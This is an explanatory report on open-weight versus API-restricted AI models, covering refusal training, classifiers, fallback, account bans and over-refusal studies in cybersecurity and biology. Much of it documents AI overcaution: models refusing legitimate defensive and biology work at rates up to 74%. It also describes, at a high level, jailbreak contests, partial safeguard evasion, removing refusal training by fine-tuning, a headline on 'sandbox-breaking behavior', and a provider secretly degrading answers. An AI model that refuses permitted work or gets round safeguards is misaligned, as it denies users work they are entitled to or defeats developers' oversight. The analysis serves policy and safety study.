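# Open-weight and API-restricted access to AI models: how large the capability gap is and what it implies for access policy

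## What does a user get with a model's weights, and what through an API?

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's text to work out a reply. Training sets the values of the weights. Some developers publish the file, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it and change it. Others keep the model closed, which means the file stays on their own machines and people send requests through an app or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). The most capable models of late 2026 are closed, and their developers restrict what the public can do with them, above all in cybersecurity and biology. Users who run into these restrictions may wonder how much more they could do if they had the weights or if the filters were off.

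Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few conditions on using or modifying it. Meta's Llama models, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the models but not for training them. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, also came with its data and training code, but its licence limits some uses.

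### Running a model oneself

Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of suitable chips, and how hard that is depends mostly on the model's size. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 at the time. With some working space, the model needs at least eight H100s, which cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original two bytes per weight, and with room for the longest texts the model accepts, it needs twelve, which cost $300,000.

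Those are early-2025 prices for one large model. Renting chips from a cloud company avoids the upfront cost, and small models run on a personal computer. Another company can also host an open-weight model and sell access through an API, so a model offered through an API is not necessarily closed. Unlike customers of a closed model, customers of an open-weight model can move the same weights to another company's machines, or to their own, where nobody else sees the data or can withdraw the model.

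### What happens to a request

With a closed model, the customer's software sends the provider a text, the name of a model and a key that identifies the account. The customer cannot see how the provider processes the request, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a fairly detailed account of its own system. Classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, check each request for signs of dangerous use. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and search results, so a web page that the user never opened can trigger a classifier.

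If the request passes, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and a classifier can still stop it partway through. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer's software then receives a normal response rather than an error, marked "refusal" and usually labelled with a category such as cyber or biology. Anthropic tells programmers to discard any text that arrived before the stop.

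A refusal of this kind can come from the classifier or from the model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that both are marked "refusal" and that the category shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. The difference matters to someone thinking of downloading a model instead, because the model's tendency to decline is part of its weights and the classifier is separate.

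### The layers of safeguards

The innermost layer of safeguards is in the weights. In refusal training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it learns to decline certain requests. They also collect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, and train the model to resist them. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the data before training, so that the model learns less of it.

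Classifiers run outside the main model, so a developer can retrain or replace one in response to a new jailbreak without changing the model itself. They also make mistakes, some of them by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin catches more harmful requests, and it means that a jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier tends to unlock something harmless. It also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

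After blocking a request, the developer may pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's apps do this automatically and notify the user, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. On the API, the refusal stands unless the programmer has turned fallback on. Some blocks have no fallback, such as Anthropic's block on attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs). OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, runs a slower second check on some flagged requests, and its help page describes an option to retry immediately on a faster, less capable model.

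This sort of fallback is visible to the user, but a provider can also weaken a model's answers without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's new Fable 5 model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that after an outcry Anthropic replaced the practice with a visible switch to another model. The episode was short, and Anthropic estimated that the restriction would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. Still, comparisons made through an API need some care, because a poor answer may come from a poor model or from a good one that its provider has restricted.

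The outermost layer of safeguards applies to the account, as OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5 describes. OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. If a business attaches a coded identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can block one user without blocking the rest. After many flagged requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything an account sends, which can delay harmless requests too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes separate thresholds and an appeals process for cybersecurity.

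Only refusal training, the innermost layer of safeguards, comes with a model's downloaded weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but another host may not, and people who run the model on their own chips aren't subject to any host's filters. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further (fine-tuning), and AISI notes that this kind of access often makes refusal training easy to reverse.

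Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. A website can stop hosting them, but people keep the copies they have already made. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix helps only those who install it.

### Between fully closed and fully open

Developers were looking for a middle course between full release and no release well before today's models. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, partly out of concern that people would use it to write fake news. Researchers at Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it.

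*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses both cases to argue that withholding part of the information is a bad way to control use. The smaller GPT-2 models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. DialoGPT users got no text at all unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. No amount of information allows only the good uses, but a developer can keep the information and let people use the tool through an interface it controls, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to remove the use controls. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was the early example. OpenAI allowed some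 applications, banned others such as spam, and judged the sensitive ones case by case.

One objection to API access is that it concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but doesn't give them a say in how others use it. The second answer is a good one. The first depends on institutions that Shevlane was proposing, and without them the companies still make the decisions.

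*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman drew these levels from systems released between 2018 and 2022. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Systems also do not always stay at the middle levels. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

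Solaiman's levels still describe most of the kinds of access that developers offer. The table omits models that are not available outside the company and adds two arrangements that developers now use for selected outsiders.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Ask questions in an app | Everything, down to which model answers after a block |
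| API | Build the model into other software; choose whether to use fallback | Weights, classifiers and accounts |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a variant on their own data, on the developer's machines | The same, and which changes to allow |
| Trusted access | Use a version with fewer safeguards, after vetting | Weights, approval and remaining safeguards |
| Evaluator access | Test a model, and sometimes its safeguards, before release | Weights and the terms of the test |
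| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Licence terms, with no technical means to enforce them |
| Fully open release | Also study the data and repeat the training | Nothing technical |

Trusted access can involve the same model that the public uses. Anthropic offers one underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Outside evaluators may get access earlier. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the latest version before its release.

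Moving down the table can give the user more control but a weaker model. A vetted security firm may have the strongest model but be unable to alter it, while someone with downloaded weights can alter everything in a model that may be weaker. Downloadable weights are also of little use to someone who cannot pay for the chips to run them, which is why Solaiman and her co-authors later separated release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people can actually use).

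### Safety gap and lag

A user may fail at a task because the interface withholds something the model can do, or because the model can't do it. A model's safety gap is the difference between what it does with its safeguards off and with them on. Lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Several groups estimate lag, including Epoch AI, which publishes the *Open-weight models* page. At any given moment, lag appears as a shortfall, the amount by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one.

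A little algebra helps to keep the two apart. Take one task, and let *A* be what a user achieves on it with the best closed model, safeguards on. Let *B* be the result with the same model and the safeguards off, and *C* the result with the best open-weight model, also without safeguards. The safety gap is *B* − *A* and the shortfall is *B* − *C*. What the user gains by giving up the filtered interface for downloaded weights is then

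*C* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) − (*B* − *C*),

or the safety gap minus the shortfall. Downloading pays, on that task, only where the filters take away more than the weaker model lacks. Note that *A* is not always zero when a classifier steps in. With fallback, it is whatever the fallback model manages, so the comparison that matters to a blocked user is between the fallback model and the open-weight one.

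A programmer who maintains a hotel's booking system might want a new calendar page. Safeguards wouldn't block this request except by mistake, so *A* and *B* are otherwise the same. Downloading a model removes no restriction that matters for this task, and if the downloaded model is weaker, the page will probably be worse. The programmer may still have good reasons to download it, such as cost or the privacy of guests' data.

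A security tester hired to break into a company's network may find a flaw and want working attack code to prove it is real. Her request looks much like a criminal's, and the contract that makes it legitimate may not appear in the text the classifier checks. The classifier blocks the request, and she gets an answer from a weaker model or none at all. An open-weight model without safeguards will at least attempt the job. If it fails, the cause is its lag behind closed models, since it has no filter left to remove. Vetted access to the closed model would then help her, because it narrows the safety gap and lets her use the stronger model.

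## How much capability do safeguards remove from the same model?

Measuring a safety gap requires testing the same model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's public Claude Fable and vetted-access Claude Mythos come close to this comparison because they have identical weights and Anthropic publishes test results for both. The two score nearly the same on ordinary programming, but Fable's safeguards remove most of the model's ability to build working attacks against software.

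### What separates Fable from Mythos

The main difference is in the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious to a separate AI model. The results of both checks together determine whether Fable may continue. If Fable is blocked, a model from Anthropic's Opus line, the next most capable, can answer instead.

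Mythos 5 still has some safeguards, since refusal training is part of the weights. When Anthropic sent a set of harmful requests to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through the API, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Comparing the two models therefore measures the effect of the outer layers of safeguards, but not of refusal training. The full safety gap, with refusal training removed as well, may be larger. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without this training and used it for some of its tests on biological weapons.

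Help Net Security reports that, while training version 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising code for AI chips. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, so comparing them would not reveal the effect of this limit.

### Three versions in five months

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It had released its previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of companies that defend important software. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner. In biology and chemistry, these safeguards covered most requests. US export controls took both versions off the market for part of June.

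Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the rule should help defenders more.

Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November and kept the same division between a public and a vetted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though the restricted subjects stayed much the same.

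| Version | What Fable blocks | Which model answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (June) | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, distillation, some work on building frontier AI | Opus 4.8 |
| 5.1 (September) | The same subjects, but Fable may search source code for flaws | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry |
| 5.2 (November) | High-risk cybersecurity such as penetration testing and writing exploits; most biology research | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |

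Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the fallback models for version 5.1. The fallback for biology users moved up to Opus 5, while the one for cybersecurity users stayed at Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is far better at attacking software. As a result, blocked cybersecurity users fall further behind with each new Mythos model.

### Small losses in programming, large ones in attack work

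On SWE-bench Pro, where a model has to fix real problems in existing software projects, Anthropic measured 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both scored 85.0%.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows a larger difference. It has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, many of them in science and engineering, including computational biology. Anthropic ran each task at least ten times, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% against 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or close to 10 points. Even with its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, and much higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3% on the public leaderboard. Mythos 5 scored about 45% on the same test, so the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was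 roughly three times as large as the reduction from safeguards.

The results are quite different for offensive cybersecurity, where Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests with fallback turned off. With fallback on, the user gets Opus 4.8's level of performance. The classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic treated Fable 5's cybersecurity performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and did not report separate scores. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

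How much capability safeguards remove depends on how close the task comes to a working attack. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 (the fallback) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a memory flaw in fully patched software | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
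| ExploitBench | Reach 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| Firefox 147 | Build a complete exploit from a known crash | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |

Opus 4.8 finds many of the same flaws as Mythos 5 and often gets partway through an attack. In the Firefox test it frequently gained some control over the program but rarely turned that into a finished exploit. A blocked user mostly loses the last part of the work. The Firefox test is easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so the 88.4% measures one stage of an attack.

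By September the gap had widened. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials (98.0%), and Opus 5 did so in 131 (52.4%). A Fable 5.1 user whose cybersecurity request was blocked got neither model, because those requests still fell back to Opus 4.8.

The table probably understates what the public loses, because Anthropic ran ExploitBench with every model's safeguards off, including those of Opus 4.8, which has its own classifiers. Anthropic warns Fable users that Opus may also block a request, leaving them to rephrase it or go without an answer.

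The published comparison for version 5.2 is between two different models without safeguards, so it does not measure a safety gap. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model for everyday work. According to an Anthropic footnote in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the two models are about equally good at finding vulnerabilities on the company's other tests. These results suggest that Mythos no longer has much of an advantage over Opus 5.5 in finding flaws when neither has safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request from a member of the public, that person gets Opus 4.8, which is two steps older.

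There are fewer figures for biology. On the hard questions of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Anthropic measured 46.1% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8, which was the fallback model at the time. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. This preference rate doesn't measure how much better Mythos 5 is, and the scientists work for the company that makes both models.

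Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that Mythos is powerful and that Fable is safe. AISI's tests give some independent support for the claim that Mythos is powerful. According to AISI findings quoted by Anthropic, early versions of Mythos 5 took over a simulated small-company network in 6 of 10 attempts and did better on expert-level tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model AISI had tested. They failed on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had beaten in 3 of 10 attempts. None of the simulated networks had human defenders.

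### How to score a blocked task

Independent testers could use Fable but not Mythos, and even Fable was hard to score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, a tester using the API has to choose between counting a blocked request as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 try it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus appears only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check the log would credit Fable with answers that Opus wrote.

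How testers count blocked questions can greatly change a model's score. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when they counted as failures. The second score is about 60% of the first, so the filters must have blocked about 40% of the questions, assuming that these were about as hard as the rest.

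Anthropic reported a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, so a user with fallback lost about one point and a user without it lost nearly 40. Opus 4.8 can take over exam questions with little loss in performance, but not exploit building. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks involve a restricted subject, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Counting blocks as failures measures the performance a company gets when its software has fallback switched off, while including the fallback's answers measures what someone using Anthropic's apps gets. A tester needs Mythos to measure the ability of the underlying model.

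Neither method would have caught Fable 5's short-lived hidden restriction on AI development, because a tester would have had no blocked tasks to count. The restriction worked by altering prompts or adjusting the model itself, according to *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

The share of blocked tasks varied widely with the kind of work. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported fallback on about 35%. The rate was this high because the classifiers often mistook science for cybersecurity or biology. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The share of blocked tasks was highest on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a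 program from its compiled form. This is legitimate engineering work, but it falls within a category that the cybersecurity classifiers block.

Task length probably explains part of the variation. Classifiers have more chances to fire during a long task, and a single block can switch the rest of the task to the weaker model. If a classifier wrongly stopped one step in a thousand, independently each time, a 5-step task would be blocked about 0.5% of the time and a 200-step task about 18% of the time. A count of sessions can hide this difference because it combines short questions with long tasks.

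The 95% figure also leaves out people who have given up on Fable or never tried it. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. A biologist who follows that advice adds no blocked sessions to the count, even though the safeguards have kept her from using the model at all.

### Why an average over all users hides the gap

A short formula puts these pieces together. Let *b* be the share of a user's tasks that the safeguards block, *s* the full model's success rate, and *f* the fallback model's success rate. Then

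expected success = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *f*.

The first term covers the tasks that get through and the second covers the blocked ones. If there is no fallback, *f* is zero. Subtracting the whole expression from *s* gives the loss due to the safeguards:

loss = *b* × (*s* − *f*).

So the loss is large only if the safeguards block much of a person's work and the fallback is much worse at that work. This loss is the safety gap *B* − *A* from the previous section, as far as comparing Mythos with Fable can measure it.

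The numbers in the next table are hypothetical. Safeguards block a general programmer on 2% of tasks, and the fallback model does those tasks nearly as well as the full model. They block a penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their systems, on 90% of tasks, and the fallback model does those tasks poorly. The last row describes a group of 99 programmers and one tester who all do the same number of tasks.

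| User | Blocked (*b*) | Full model (*s*) | Fallback (*f*) | Success with fallback | Success without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General programmer | 2% | 80% | 70% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Penetration tester | 90% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 8% |
| Average of the group | 2.9% | 80% | varies | 79.3% | 77.7% |

For the programmer the sum is 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 70 = 79.8, a loss of 0.2 points. For the tester it is 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 20 = 26, a loss of 54 points. Across the group, 97% of tasks go through without a block and the average loss is about 0.7 points, but testers, who are one person in a hundred, account for nearly three-quarters of that loss.

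An overall statistic such as Anthropic's 95% can therefore be accurate and still be almost useless to a security tester or a biologist, who needs *b*, *s* and *f* for their own kind of work.

The formula can be checked against results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the benchmark. Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, and that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a block and finished on Opus 4.8. The formula predicts a score of 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%, for Fable 5, which scored 84.3%.

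Chance could account for much of the difference, since Anthropic ran only 445 trials each for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. But there are also reasons to expect the formula to overestimate Fable's score. It uses each model's average over all tasks, and Opus may be further behind on the blocked tasks. Opus also had to take over a job that another model had started. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the trials with no block, blocks lowered its score on the affected trials by an average of about 18 points, compared with the overall gap of 5 points between Mythos and Opus. Estimating the loss properly requires measuring *s* and *f* on the blocked tasks alone, which general benchmark scores rarely allow.

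### Users who try to evade the filters

Anthropic's tests, in which Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks, included no attempt to get around the safeguards. The result therefore applies to someone who asks openly, as a security tester with a signed contract would. For someone who can evade the filters, *b* is smaller, and so is the loss of capability.

Evading the safeguards has proved difficult but not impossible. In a public contest against safeguards very similar to those of Fable 5, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks, and no method worked across tasks. AISI got answers to single questions within hours. After about two more days, it got some steps of longer attacks, but it could not reliably complete them in the time it had. For version 5.1, Anthropic reports that one outside team spent about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from Fable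 alone.

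## What do safety filters cost people with legitimate work?

Safety filters also block people who aren't trying to get around them. Harmless and harmful requests can look identical, and developers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Studies have found that models refuse anywhere from almost none to about three-quarters of legitimate requests, depending on the model and the kind of work.

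### Why filters block harmless requests

Much of the work in biology and cybersecurity is dual-use, meaning it can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, people who clean up after a break-in and people who write malware both need to know how a malicious program can survive a restart.

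Legitimate and harmful requests often differ only in who is asking and with whose permission, and the text of a request rarely proves either. For this reason, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four classes. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which Anthropic acknowledges is everyday work for security professionals. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They should allow benign work, such as debugging, log analysis and responding to a break-in, but their safety margin causes them to block some of that too.

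Legitimate users lose access in two ways. Some are blocked on purpose, as when Anthropic blocks a penetration tester. A more accurate classifier would still block her, so she needs different rules or a way to prove who she is. Others are blocked by mistake, such as a programmer whose debugging session triggers the filter, and a more accurate classifier would help them. Published counts of blocks usually combine the two.

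### The price of a wider margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks a request. Lowering this threshold blocks more misuse but also more harmless work. Because harmful requests are rare, the change can block many more additional harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier can be set at either of two thresholds. The higher threshold catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, or about 50 in every 10,000. The lower threshold catches 99% and blocks 5%, or about 500. For each additional harmful request it catches, the lower threshold blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones. A developer who thinks one missed request could contribute to a pandemic may accept that tradeoff, but it is harder to justify where the likely harm is small.

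Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it tightened the cybersecurity filter further within weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. After the US government learned of this and imposed export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag routine coding and debugging more often. Yet Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models, including its Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could already find the same flaws.

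### Refusals in cyber defence

The clearest evidence on cybersecurity comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges in which the students asked AI models for help with authorised defensive work. It counted outright refusals, deflections and answers too generic to act on.

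By this measure, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% for malware analysis. No model refused a request about log analysis, which uses few attack-related terms.

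The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. However, the words alone predicted refusals poorly. A numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted them well, so the models were probably reacting to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests.

Students who said they were authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who didn't. People may mention permission more often when a task looks suspicious, so the researchers also rewrote prompts to remove the claim, and the rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop could come from asking again, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of permission, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about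 ten of these. It is safer to conclude only that claiming permission doesn't help, which makes sense because an attacker can make the same claim.

All three models date from 2024, and their refusals probably came from training. Anthropic had no classifier that blocked cybersecurity requests even on the much later Opus 4.6. The study therefore shows how refusal training affects defenders, and current classifiers may do better or worse.

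### Refusals in biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests current filters on realistic biology research. It uses agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using files and software tools. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 are "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard concealed in the attached data. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as an antivenom developer would. One red-team task is to plan the production of a protein that the attached file shows to be a toxin.

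The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than the dangerous red-team tasks. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. One would expect this if filters respond mostly to wording, since the antivenom request names a toxin and the request to produce a toxin does not.

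With GPT-5.5, the API filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before the model could start, and the model declined another 4%. In a second version of the test, the researchers told the agent that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and had it decide whether to accept. One GPT-5.5 configuration then refused 60% of routine tasks, two-thirds of them through the API filter and one-third through the model's own judgement. The first version's total of 44% is the better estimate for a biologist who simply asks for help, because it matches her situation. The filter caused most of the refusals in both versions, and making the model less cautious would not have prevented those refusals.

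The second version slightly improved detection of real hazards. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%, though the filters left few runs in which the models themselves could either refuse or comply.

Wintermute and colleagues claim only that scientific journals published the work behind the routine tasks, not that the tasks are perfectly safe. Some of the researchers also face the refusals they are measuring. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

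*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals of harmless requests. The team, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, put 542 expert-written questions to 52 models, ten times each. Models should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for the general public and should answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and most of the questions they refused were close to dangerous subjects.

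| Study | Legitimate requests | Models tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 exchanges from a cyber-defence competition | 3 models from 2024 | 6.6% to 19.5% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 research tasks with files and tools | 16 combinations of model and software | 7% to 74% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 single questions on harmless biology | 52 models | About 0% to 24% |

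The two biology studies differ partly because they define legitimate work differently. The questions that a model should refuse under BioTIER's scoring include 149 about real research that someone could exploit, such as general methods for engineering viruses. BioTIER recommends giving verified researchers access, but a refusal on these questions still counts as a success, even though it would delay a virologist without that access. The tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are also longer, and a block at any step can end the whole task. *RefusalBench* (2026) isolates the effect of perceived risk more directly, using sets of three prompts that differ only in the biological target.

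### Better filters and looser filters

BioTIER also shows that a model can refuse more misuse without blocking more harmless work. In July 2026 Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the questions it should refuse, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter to the API. The rate at which it answered harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, the refusal rate for questions that should be refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, while Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Users can therefore find that a model has become stricter or looser under the same name.

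It is harder to tell how much misuse the strict filters prevent, because a person can take the same question to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 questions that a model should refuse. BioTIER doesn't measure whether those answers were correct or useful, and a strong model's help could be much more useful than a weak one's. Still, a strict filter on one model hinders its legitimate users just as much whether or not an attacker can use another model.

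### How Anthropic narrowed Fable's filter

Fable's biology filter is the best-documented case of a developer correcting an overly broad safeguard. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block and allow, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. People could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

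Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which is why Anthropic continued to advise professional biologists against using Fable. The 85% is an average over the biology questions Fable's users ask, and it fell mainly because ordinary health and education questions now got through, so a virologist may have noticed little change.

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity filter in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Some of this reduction came from a more precise classifier and some from the new permission to search source code for flaws. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic was still keeping a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and the model's filters remained more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

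Blocks fell by 55% with version 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reports drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the August and November figures applied to the same mix of requests, Fable would now block about 9% as many biology requests as at launch (0.15 × 0.60). Anthropic has removed most of the accidental blocks on everyday questions, but professional biologists are still blocked by design unless they qualify for vetted access to Mythos.

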